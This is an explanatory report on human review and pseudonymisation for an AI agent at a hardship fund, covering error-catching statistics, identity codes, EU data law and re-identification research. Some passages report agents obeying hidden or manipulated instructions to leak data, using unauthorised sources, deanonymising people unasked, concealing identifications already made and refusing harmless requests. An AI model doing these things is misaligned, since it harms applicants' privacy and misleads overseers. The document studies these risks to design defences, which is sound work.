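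The EDPS checklist is firmer than the AEPD about having a second reviewer. It calls for more than one person to independently review any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and for a set procedure to resolve disagreements. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%.

The two officers' mistakes are probably not independent. If both see the same persuasive recommendation, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second review adds little. It adds even less if the second officer can see that the first has approved. The EDPS distinguishes this sequential review from parallel review, in which neither officer knows the other's answer. Parallel review is better for catching errors, but sequential review lets the second officer examine the first one's reasoning.

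A second reviewer, even a fully independent one, may not be worth the money for ordinary payments. With the earlier figures, if each officer catches 70% of the errors they see, the first check saves an average of £14. The second officer can catch only errors that the first one missed, so the second check saves an average of £4.20, barely more than its £4 cost. Two reviewers make more sense where an error could put an applicant in danger or leave a family homeless.

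There is a strong practical case for limiting reviewers' workload, but the right limit isn't obvious. An officer who has to clear 200 cases in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, the officer can review only 20 cases in that time. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes per round, so their experiment can't show whether more time would have helped. The fund could time several officers doing careful reviews, set a quota from the results, and then test whether officers catch more errors under it.

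The evidence that training helps is mixed. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training later showed less automation bias. Wilson and colleagues tried a more general approach, in which some participants took a test of their unconscious racial associations before the résumé task. Taking the test was associated with a shift of about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Showing officers ten payslips that the agent misread is probably a better use of an hour than a general lesson about bias.

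### Measuring with planted errors

The fund can judge all of these remedies more easily if it knows what share of errors its officers catch, which it can measure by planting some. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught them. The EDPS checklist recommends planted anomalies where they won't harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. The Dutch draft calls the practice "mystery shopping".

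The fund could create fictional applications, each with a known error. In one, the agent has read a weekly wage as a monthly one. In another, it has addressed a letter about an applicant's debts to the landlord. These cases would appear at unpredictable times in the officers' normal queue, and the software would block any payment or letter even if an officer approved it. Real applicants shouldn't have to wait longer because of the test.

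Suppose the officers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, which is 70%. Twenty cases are few, so luck could have moved the result a long way in either direction. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.7, n is the number of cases, 20, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 48% to 85%, so the officers may be catching fewer than half of such errors or more than four in five.

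Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. Reviewing the fund's ordinary payments breaks even when officers catch 20% of errors, so catching 48% would still justify the cost. But if the errors are letters that reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, a 15% miss rate is too high, and the true rate could be 52%.

More planted errors narrow the interval. If the officers caught 140 of 200, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would be about 63% to 76%. The fund should avoid ranking individual officers on a handful of cases, because an officer who catches three of five has a rate of 60% with an interval of about 23% to 88%.

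An officer who refused everything would catch all 20 errors, so the fund should also plant correct cases and report how many the officers wrongly stop alongside the catch rate. It should not plant errors so often that officers start looking for them. The EDPS notes that attention declines when failures are rare, so officers who expect an error in every tenth case will probably do better on the test than in an ordinary week.

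Planted errors also test only mistakes that somebody at the fund has thought of. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a sample of past decisions as well, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes. An audit can find unexpected kinds of error, such as the agent confusing two benefits with similar names. But it happens after the decisions are made, so some applicants will already have been harmed.

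### When review makes a bad system look safe

Some critics think human review can do harm even when everyone involved means well. According to the Dutch draft, the researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner warned at an event in September 2024 that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by an organisation's choice to use an algorithm or by its poor design. Human review is then only a superficial fix for a process that was already flawed.

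Suppose the fund's directors know that the agent misreads 8% of handwritten payslips, and they assign an officer to check the payslips instead of fixing the agent. They truthfully reassure applicants that a person reviews every decision. When the fund wrongly refuses a family, the directors blame the officer who approved the agent's decision. They keep using the agent, which is easier to defend because an officer reviews its work.

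The EDPS describes a similar case, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS adds that relying on people to catch errors can discourage an organisation from testing its software properly.

This objection is very strong against a review that nobody measures, but weaker against one that the organisation tests and that can stop the system. If the fund's officers catch 70% of the agent's errors on handwritten payslips, 2.4% of those payslips will still lead to a wrong recommendation that nobody stops. The directors, a regulator or a journalist can compare that figure with the error rate of staff working without the agent. An officer with the authority to halt the agent can also do so when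 the same mistake keeps appearing. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into use until its developers have fixed it.

The reply holds only if the fund acts on what it measures. Before the agent goes live, the fund should decide how many uncaught errors it will tolerate, and it should switch the agent off if there are more. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that organisations justify their use of automated decisions in detailed reports and disclose how well human oversight performs in tests. Publishing the results would make it harder for the directors to ignore bad ones.

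Measurement can't settle whether the fund should make a particular decision at all. According to the Dutch draft, attention to human review can hide the possibility that the decision itself is unethical. If the fund's rules refused help to anyone who had missed an earlier appointment, a well-trained officer with plenty of time could apply them perfectly and still turn away someone who had been in hospital.

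## How can an agent work without seeing who someone is?

Most of the hardship fund's work does not depend on who an applicant is. The agent needs to know an applicant's income, rent and household size, but the fund needs their name only to write to them or pay them. The usual way to make an agent identity-blind is to replace each identifier with a code before the agent reads anything, then put the real value back only inside the tool that needs it.

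### One email in four steps

Suppose an applicant sends the fund this email:

> Hello, I'm Maria Lopes. My son Tiago starts chemotherapy on Monday and we can't pay the gas bill. Can someone ring me on 07700 900142? Thanks, Maria

Software on the fund's own computers looks for identifiers before anything goes to the language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The software can find a phone number by its format. Names have no fixed format, so it also needs a small model trained to recognise them. In this email it should find the sender's address, the phone number, both names and the "Maria" in the signature.

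Next, the software replaces each identifier with a code and records the pair in the identity store. Both mentions of Maria get the same code, so the agent can tell that one person wrote and signed the email. The agent receives this version:

> Hello, I'm PERSON-1. My son PERSON-2 starts chemotherapy on Monday and we can't pay the gas bill. Can someone ring me on PHONE-1? Thanks, PERSON-1

The agent then reasons over the codes. It marks the case as urgent and drafts a reply to EMAIL-1: "Dear PERSON-1, an officer will ring you on PHONE-1 today."

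In the last step, the mail tool looks up the codes, replaces them with the real values and sends the reply. Its confirmation contains Maria's address, so the software replaces that with a code too before the agent reads it.

| Step | What the agent holds | What the mail tool holds | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Nothing | The original email | The time and the number of identifiers found |
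| Replace | The coded email | The original email | The coded email |
| Reason | The coded email and a coded draft | The original email and the coded draft | The coded draft |
| Restore | "Sent to EMAIL-1" | The reply with Maria's real name, address and number | The coded reply and "Sent to EMAIL-1" |

An auditor can follow the case in this log without learning Maria's name. The AEPD also recommends pseudonymising logs of what staff ask an agent to do, because a record of their requests can become a profile of them.

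The codes hide whose son is ill but not the illness, and someone who knows the family might recognise them from what is left.

The codes also don't stop the agent from sending data it can't read. If a hidden instruction gets the agent to write "PHONE-1" in an email to a stranger, the mail tool will replace the code with Maria's number. The tool should restore each value only for set purposes, such as putting her number in a message to Maria or to the officer on her case. The policy check at the gate also needs the real recipient, because the code EMAIL-1 doesn't show whether the address belongs to an applicant or a landlord.

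### Codes or realistic substitutes

Some systems replace personal details with invented ones instead of visible codes. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) describes a method in which a language model on the organisation's own computers turns "John Doe" into "David Smith" and gives him a matching email address. The text stays fluent, and if the model misses a real name, an outsider can't easily tell it from the invented ones.

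But errors in restoring the original are harder to notice than with codes like PERSON-1, because a letter that begins "Dear David Smith" looks finished even if the name is wrong. The method's prompt also includes an instruction to replace every number, including dates, which would make a payslip useless to the fund. The fund would do better with visible codes, and it should leave wages and rent as they are.

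*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a more selective system that runs on the user's device. It encrypts phone and card numbers into values that still look like phone and card numbers, and replaces names and places with others from a dictionary. The substitutes change with each session, so the company running the language model can't use them to link two conversations.

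In tests on 11,322 identifiers, the system detected 97.9% and protected 95.2% of those it detected. It therefore protected about 93% of the total (0.979 × 0.952) and left about 770 identifiers exposed.

### Giving an answer instead of the data

An agent often needs only a fact derived from the data, not the data themselves. If the fund helps only adults, ordinary software can check an applicant's date of birth and send the agent "over 18: yes". It could also send "lives in the borough: yes" without the address.

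This works when the fund can write the rule in advance. It is less suitable for judging whether an applicant has a good reason for high heating costs. It can also hide mistakes, because an agent that sees only "income below the limit: yes" cannot notice that the software read a weekly wage as a monthly one. Someone still needs to check the software against real payslips.

Enough yes-or-no answers can also reveal the original value. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so n answers can distinguish 2ⁿ values. Seven answers can distinguish 128 values, which is enough to find anyone's exact age if the agent can choose the questions, so the fund should offer a short, fixed list of answers.

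### Splitting the task between steps

Even when a task needs someone's name, most of its steps may not. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that replies to email. The spelling check needs the message text but not the recipient's name, while the sending step needs the name but doesn't have to analyse the content.

The fund could divide its own work in the same way. The step that assesses income would receive the figures on the payslip but no bank account number. The payment step would receive the account number and the amount, but not the reasons for the grant.

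The steps have to be separate in practice. If one model does all of them in a single conversation, the payslip is still in its context when it makes the payment. Each step should start with a fresh context and its own permissions, and ordinary software should pass on only the fields that the next step needs. The AEPD suggests adding filters between steps, possibly using small language models, to detect personal data that the next step doesn't need.

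Telling an agent to ignore unnecessary data is weaker than blocking its access, because the agent can still reach the data. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of web agents, found that when agents lacked information for a task, they turned to sources they were not authorized to use. Manipulated guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had collected. Telling them to use only the necessary data reduced the leaks only partly, and the agents completed fewer tasks. An agent that receives the code PHONE-1 in place of a phone number should therefore have no access to the inbox that holds the real number.

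A split can also fail if the pieces later come back together. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps the label when the agent combines that piece with others. It was the only protection they surveyed that covered both leaks from combined data and leaks between sessions.

### Keeping each case's memory apart

To keep one applicant's details out of another's case, the AEPD advises organisations to consider separating an agent's memory by type of work, case and user, with a shared part for the organisation's own policies. The fund's agent could then access the fund's payslip rules in every case, but details of Tiago's treatment only in Maria's case.

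The separation can be physical, or it can depend on labels that the agent's searches must follow. Labels are easier to add to an existing system, but a single faulty search can bypass them. The AEPD also suggests turning off lasting memory for risky parts of a task. Telling the agent to disregard what it has stored does not turn that memory off.

The codes should also change from case to case. If Maria is PERSON-1 in her own application and PERSON-7 in her neighbour's, a note that leaks from one case is harder to connect with the other. But the agent then can't see whether Maria has applied before. The software that manages the identity store could supply only the fact the agent needs, such as "grant in the past twelve months: yes", so the agent doesn't have to open her earlier file.

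### How much the detectors miss

All of this depends on finding the identifiers first. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five existing open tools on invented contracts, medical summaries, business letters and similar documents in Russian and UK English. In the final test, on 1,000 documents per language, the best tools left at least one whole name, number or other identifying value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the UK ones.

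The best UK tool, GLiNER Guard, was much better than that figure suggests at finding any single value. It found 95.4% of structured identifiers, such as NHS and card numbers, and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations. But a UK document contained about 26 such values, and one miss was enough to expose something. If a detector finds each value with probability r and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of k values is

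1 − rᵏ

With r = 0.97 and k = 26, the chance is about 55%. To keep it below 2%, the detector could miss only about one value in 1,300. Real misses tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the formula is only a rough guide. Even so, a fund that buys a "97% accurate" tool should expect many of its longer files to leak at least one value.

The difficult documents contained typing errors, odd spacing or numbers written in unusual ways, such as spelled out as words. GLiNER Guard left a whole value visible in 86% of these documents and in 38% of the clean ones. It sometimes hid a full name in the body of a letter but missed the same name in the signature.

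Beskorovainyi also built a tool that combines two existing tools and, after finding a name once, hides it throughout the document. It left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of the UK documents and 0.3% of the Russian ones. The test documents were all synthetic and came from the same generator Beskorovainyi had used to develop the tool. The hardship fund receives photographed payslips and hurried emails, so it should test any detector on a sample of its own files.

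### What hiding details costs

Hiding too much can make the agent worse at its job. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same 6,210 questions from eleven standard tests, with and without codes. The codes usually lowered the scores, but by widely varying amounts. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two strongest models, lost 6.9 percentage points on average, while the weakest lost 2.3.

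The largest losses came on a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 80% to 32%. Deußer and colleagues think this test relies heavily on exact names. But four of the five models did better with codes on a test for common misconceptions, perhaps because familiar names had prompted them to repeat false claims.

Some of the losses came from hiding details that didn't need to be hidden. The software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and the model chose the wrong answer. In another question, it replaced two exchange rates with codes, and the model answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. A fund that replaced an applicant's wages with a code could get similar errors. Replacing the applicant's name, Maria Lopes, should do less damage, because the name probably gives a language model no useful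 information.

Consistent codes worked better than blanking out details. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 70% with consistent codes, about the same as with the original text. Its score fell to 58% when the software replaced details with only general labels such as "city", and to 52% when it replaced every hidden detail with the same marker. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

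All five models date from 2024, so the exact losses may not apply to current models. Some of the changes also came from the scoring method, such as when an answer was in a format that the marking software wasn't built to handle.

### Asking the agent to use less

A simpler option is to give the agent everything and ask it to use only what it needs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a site for software developers. Each task came with a private document, such as a chat between colleagues, that contained useful facts and sensitive ones the task didn't need. In one task, an agent commented on a software change as asked, but also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

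The researchers then added a prompt that explained which information was sensitive and gave worked examples. The table shows the results for four of the six models.

| Model | Tasks without a leak: before → after | Tasks completed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% → 91.5% | 45.5% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% → 82.1% | 34.1% → 32.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2% → 93.9% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
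| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% → 93.5% | 35.0% → 30.9% |

The prompt helped every model, but none avoided leaks completely. Most of the improvement came from forum posts, where the agents had written the most text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 forum-post tasks without the prompt and in 18 with it. On comments about software changes, the prompt made almost no difference (10 of 20 tasks without it, 11 with it). The agents also completed fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless requests. These models are old, and current agents would complete more of the tasks.

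Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o remove unnecessary details before the agent started, but the results were unsatisfactory. This is only weak evidence against replacing names with codes, which is easier. A detector has to recognise that "Tiago" is a name, whereas GPT-4o had to decide which facts would be needed for a task that wasn't finished.

### Ordinary failures

The software can assign the wrong code even when it finds every name. If Maria's mother is also called Maria Lopes and lives with her, the software may give both women the same code. The agent would then add the mother's pension to Maria's wages and might refuse the grant. The software can also make the opposite mistake and give a new code to a payslip made out to "M. Lopes", so the agent decides it belongs to someone else.

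Beskorovainyi's tool gives a mention its own code when it cannot confidently match it to a person. This risks splitting one person across two codes, but for the fund that is better than risking merging two people under one. An unexplained PERSON-3 on a payslip prompts someone to ask about it, while two incomes under one code look normal.

Codes can also hide how people are related. In one of Deußer and colleagues' medical questions, the software replaced "his wife" with an invented full name, so the text no longer showed that the two people were married. The fund's software should leave words such as "son" and "landlord" in place. If a relationship is clear only from the full file, the software could add it to the code, as in "PERSON-2, child of PERSON-1".

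In some languages, such as Russian, names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the software can't just paste the original name back in. Beskorovainyi's tool correctly restored only about 95% of the name codes in Russian replies, and its errors included turning a surname into its plural. In English, it failed once in 760 replies.

Language models also invent codes. In Beskorovainyi's tests, they sometimes wrote "ORG_2" in a reply when the document had named only one organisation. Software cannot restore a code it never issued, so the fund's mail tool should refuse to send a message that contains an invented code.

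Text detectors don't check images, so if an applicant attaches a photograph of a payslip, an agent that can read images will see the name on it, however carefully the software has coded the email. File names such as "Lopes_payslip.pdf" also reveal names. The fund could extract the text from each image on its own computers, code it and keep the original away from the agent. The software may misread blurred figures, though, so the officer should be able to check the original.

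Agents that operate a phone or computer through screenshots have this problem at every step. *CAPED* (Shen, 2026) describes a system that works out what the task needs and masks other private content on the phone before a remote agent sees the screen. It reduced leaks in 28 test tasks, but in a broader test, agents still completed fewer tasks with it. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports that agents did better when they could see the private details a task required, but still worse than with the full screen. Its detector missed some private details and covered others that the agent needed.

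Identifiers can also come back through a tool. If the fund's agent looks up TENANCY-1 in an outside register, the result may include Maria's full name and address. A bounced email can return the whole restored message. So the fund has to run every tool result through the detector, using the same codes as the rest of the case, before the agent reads it.

### Does a coded application remain personal data?

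The coded email still counts as personal data for the hardship fund, because the fund holds the identity store. The fund therefore needs a lawful basis for using the email, must keep it secure and must include it if Maria asks for her data.

The position of the company that runs the language model is less clear, because it may receive only the coded text. The main EU judgment on this is EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board had given Deloitte coded comments from people affected by the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. Some of these people complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the EDPS agreed that it should have.

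The Court of Justice held that a personal opinion is information about the person who holds it. But the comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them.

The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte. An organisation that can identify people must name the recipients of their data when it collects the data, whether or not the recipients can identify them. So an EU charity in the fund's position would have to tell applicants that an outside AI company receives their applications, even if the company sees only codes.

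The charity should also not assume that the AI company holds no personal data. The detectors that Beskorovainyi tested would regularly miss real names, which the company would then receive. The charity should therefore sign the same data protection contract that it would need if it sent the applications without codes.

### The proposed EU rules on pseudonymisation

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person it related to. If that organisation passed the information to someone who could identify the person, the information would become personal data only for the recipient.

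The EDPB and the EDPS objected. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they wanted the definition to state what personal data are rather than what they are not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide through later rules when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because that decision would determine how far data protection law applies.

According to White, the Council's position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the new wording would clarify when someone counts as identifiable.

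When a company that can't identify anyone passes coded data to one that can, the preamble to the Council of the EU's draft of 22 June treats the data as personal for both companies. The October wording may differ. Under the June draft, if an AI company gave Maria's coded email to a data broker that could recognise the family, the AI company would have data protection duties too.

The draft would also have the EDPB publish an opinion on which techniques work and when coded data no longer identify anyone to an outsider. Each organisation would still have to show that its own coding is good enough. Pseudonymisation would not be compulsory in every case.

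Some critics wanted a clearer rule in the law itself. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued in June that the Council was cutting the legal text and giving regulators more power to interpret it. A small charity would find a fixed rule easier to follow, but whether an outsider can identify someone depends on the tools available, which improve faster than legislators can amend the GDPR. The amendment is not yet law, so EU organisations still have to apply the existing definition as the Court interpreted it in EDPS v SRB.

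## Can the agent work out the identity anyway?

The coded version of Maria Lopes's email no longer contains her name, but it still describes a parent whose son starts chemotherapy on Monday and who can't pay the gas bill. If she lives in a small town, an agent that can search the local news might work out who she is. Even without a search, it might guess from the way she writes that PERSON-1 is a woman.

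Re-identification means linking a record to a particular person. Attribute inference means working out a hidden trait, such as sex or ethnicity, and an agent can do it without knowing whose record it is reading. Re-identification matters most when the fund hides names for privacy, but attribute inference is the greater worry when the fund hides them so that the agent will judge applicants impartially, because an agent that infers sex can still treat women differently.

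A language model can infer personal details from medical notes even after the identifiers are removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to guess the missing details. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For the patient's borough, it scored 78 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, only slightly below the 83 it scored with the identifiers left in.

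But when Jiang and colleagues estimated how often these guesses would lead to the right patient, the highest figure was 0.34%, or about one in 300. Always guessing the most common traits would have succeeded 0.0091% of the time at best. The notes hid most patients' identities fairly well, even though they would not hide a patient's sex. The estimate assumes that the person guessing has the hospital's full patient list, which few outsiders do, and picks at random among the patients who match. A determined person would do better than picking at random.

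### Why combinations identify people

Suppose the fund's town has 10,000 residents, and each application shows the applicant's birth year (80 possible values), sex (2) and district (10). That makes 80 × 2 × 10 = 1,600 combinations, so each one describes about six residents on average. If applications also show occupation (20), there are 32,000 combinations, with an average of about 0.3 residents each.

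If residents were spread at random over the combinations, the chance that a given resident shares theirs with nobody would be about

e⁻ᵐ

where m is the average number of residents per combination. With m = 6.25, only about 0.2% of residents are unique, which is 19 people. With m = 0.31, about 73% are, or 7,300 people. Real towns are less even than this. A 30-year-old shop assistant probably has some company, while a 91-year-old man in the smallest district may be unique before anyone asks what he did for a living.

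The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made the problem famous in 2000 by reporting that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans. A later analysis of the same census put the figure at 61%, as Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*.

Sweeney also introduced k-anonymity, a standard for measuring the risk. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. With k = 5, someone who knows an applicant's birth year, sex and district can narrow the search to no fewer than five records. If the fund dropped the occupation and replaced birth years with ten-year bands, there would be 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 combinations, with an average of about 60 residents each. This would not guarantee k = 5, because only some residents apply and a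 few combinations will be rare. The fund would still have to count its records, then merge or remove any combination that appears in fewer than five.

K-anonymity does not stop attribute inference. Suppose five men in their sixties from one district have applied to the fund, and all five mention a cancer diagnosis. A neighbour who sees the records and knows that one of these men applied can tell that he has cancer, without knowing which record is his. K-anonymity also requires someone to decide in advance which details count as quasi-identifiers, which is manageable for a form with four boxes but much harder for an email, where any sentence might contain one. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a tool for replacing identifiers in clinical notes, does not claim that the resulting text is k-anonymous, because combinations of age, date and place can remain.

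Details also build up over a conversation. Weatherhead and colleagues simulated doctors describing 5,000 invented patients to a chatbot, adding one general detail at a time, such as the patient's decade of age or main diagnosis. By the end, 79.9% of the patients matched fewer than five records in a database of 133,262. This typically took seven details, or four when the rarest came first. To re-identify a patient, somebody would still need both the conversation and a real database to compare it with. But a filter that checks each message separately would have approved every one. An agent that handles a case over several weeks builds up details in the same way.

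### What language models infer from text

People reveal a lot without stating it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 worked out from the comment that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time.

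The researchers then used commercial software to mask places, ages, employers and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. Masking worked best where the writer had stated the trait outright, cutting accuracy by 41 percentage points. In the hardest cases, where the human labellers had to work the trait out, it cut accuracy by only 8 points. The labels were the researchers' own judgements, so some guesses scored as correct may have been wrong about the actual person.

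Newer tests have found the same weakness. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran 12 masking tools on invented conversations and meetings built around realistic American profiles, then had GPT-4.1 guess the hidden details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. When the text stated details in their usual form, masking cut the re-identification rate from about 100% to an average of 44%. When the text used slang or odd formatting, the rate was still 69% after masking. When the text only implied the details, masking cut the rate only from 32% to 28%. They chose profiles that were easy to single out, so the rates for ordinary people would be lower.

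Removing a trait's obvious signs can leave new ones. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Software had anonymised the résumés and made their wording gender-neutral. It found that gender was still easy to recover, and that one of the most reliable clues to a woman's résumé was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. People may not write about themselves as language models do, so the fund would need to test its own applications.

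Re-identification from text has also become much easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports that the agent in the web-search experiment described earlier correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%) from profiles without direct identifiers. About 90% of the names it gave were right, and each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interviews, although the researchers could not fully confirm those matches.

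The researchers also tested whether language models could match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's Hacker News accounts, among about 89,000 candidates. At a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were right, the models found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. All of these users had publicly linked their two accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The models also did better when they had more text. In a similar test on film discussions, they could match 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

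Some kinds of record have been harder to re-identify. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, found that language models could often name the subjects of anonymised Wikipedia articles but struggled with Swiss court decisions. They judged the risk to be minimal in most cases "for now". Those models are three years old, so it would be risky for a court to rely on the result today.

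### What tools add

An agent with web search or access to a customer database can look up what the software removed. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on 822 interviews that a language model wrote from real people's public web pages, without giving their names. When told to identify the people, the five best agents named between 47.0% and 48.3% of them. Agents named the right person 91% of the time once that person appeared in their search results. Keeping agents from reaching pages about the person would therefore prevent many identifications.

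An agent without search could still identify some people. Three of the models named between 15% and 28% of the people in the test without searching, using information from their training. Everyone in the test had a public presence online, while most of the fund's applicants are much less well known. But one local news story about raising money for Tiago's treatment could be enough to identify Maria.

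A database can reveal identities just as the web can, even if nobody asks the agent to identify anyone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person in both. The user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. The agents didn't need to identify anyone to answer it, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 46 of 60 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 8. Finding a match in tables this small is much easier than in a real customer database.

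Adding a privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's rate from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked it to find a named customer, the same instruction cut its task score from 0.99 to 0.45. The fund sometimes has a good reason to match records, such as checking whether someone has already had a grant, so ordinary software with access to the identity store would be better for that check.

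Telling an agent not to identify people can also hide an identification without preventing it. Wen and Li gave agents this instruction for 143 interviews. At least one agent had previously identified the person in each interview. The average share of people named fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it. In those cases, the person's details had gone to a search engine, and their name was in the agent's working context, from which it could reach a log or a later step.

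The fund therefore has to limit what the agent can look up, as well as the text it receives. The agent that assesses Maria's coded application should not be able to search the web, open old case files or run general searches of the customer database.

### How to test blindness before deployment

The fund should first check that its software removes the identifiers it is supposed to. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of software that sorts CVs, used 300 CVs in which the auditors knew where every identifier was. The software removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. It also failed to recognise names with a middle initial, so it left "Ada K. Lovelace" in. After the auditors fixed this, the software removed 96.6% of surnames.

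To test for attribute inference, the fund can take past applications for which it knows the hidden trait and code them exactly as the agent would receive them. A separate model then guesses the trait. The fund compares the model's score with the base rate, which is the score from always guessing the most common answer.

Suppose 60% of 500 test applications come from women. Anyone who always guesses "woman" will be right 60% of the time, and luck could move a score by about 4 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500)). A score of 62% could therefore be luck, but 78% means the model is using clues in the applications. The fund can then remove one kind of detail at a time and repeat the test to find which details give the clues.

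Overall accuracy can hide a leak when the trait is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants belong to a small religious minority. Always guessing "no" is right 95% of the time. A model that flags 40 applicants and is right about 30 of them is 97% accurate, which looks like a trivial improvement. But an applicant it flags has a 75% chance of belonging to the minority, compared with 5% overall. The fund should record how many members of the group the model flags and how many of its flags are wrong.

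To test for re-identification, the fund should count how many people still fit the description. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes such a test for a group of medical agents. A separate model reads all the messages that the specialist agents receive during a hospital visit and pieces together the patient's age, symptoms and other details. Software then counts how many of the 205,504 patients in a registry match those details. The test combines the messages because each one might be harmless alone.

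The guessing model should have the same tools as the real agent, or the test will underestimate the risk. But testing web search on real applications would send applicants' details to a search engine. The fund could instead invent applications that use the real ages, jobs and districts of staff who volunteer.

The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, recommends a similar exercise called the motivated intruder test. According to SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance*, the test checks whether a determined person with access to resources could identify people from the data. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* gives two signs to look for: whether someone can isolate one person's records, and whether they can link those records together. Krčo and colleagues note that the guidance now requires organisations to consider the risk from language models too.

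The fund should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the agent's tools or the application form. An application that was safe with an older model might not be safe with a newer one. Wen and Li found that, on the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, used web search to name 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

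### Why a failed guess doesn't prove safety

A model may fail to identify someone because it refuses to guess. Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their guesser partly because GPT-5 often declined to guess people's details. A fund that tested with GPT-5 could mistake those refusals for good masking. It should count refusals separately and test with more than one model and more than one prompt.

The guesser may also lack knowledge that a real reader has. A landlord knows what rent Maria pays, and a colleague may remember her son's illness. No test can include everything people in her town know, or news published after the test.

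Small tests can also miss rare failures. If the guesser identifies none of 100 applicants, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 150 people among 5,000 applicants. Those people are more likely than other applicants to have a rare illness, an unusual job or a large family, and they may be harmed most by being identified.

An agent might also respond to a clue without being able to name the trait behind it. Asking the agent to guess the trait would not detect this. The fund would have to compare the agent's recommendations for different groups, which would test fairness rather than what the text reveals.

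### Is imperfect masking still worth it?

Masking can be useful even if a determined investigator could defeat it, because most people who see an applicant's file aren't trying to identify the applicant. A technician who opens a log to fix a fault has no reason to find out who PERSON-1 is, but would learn Maria's name and her son's illness if the log contained them.

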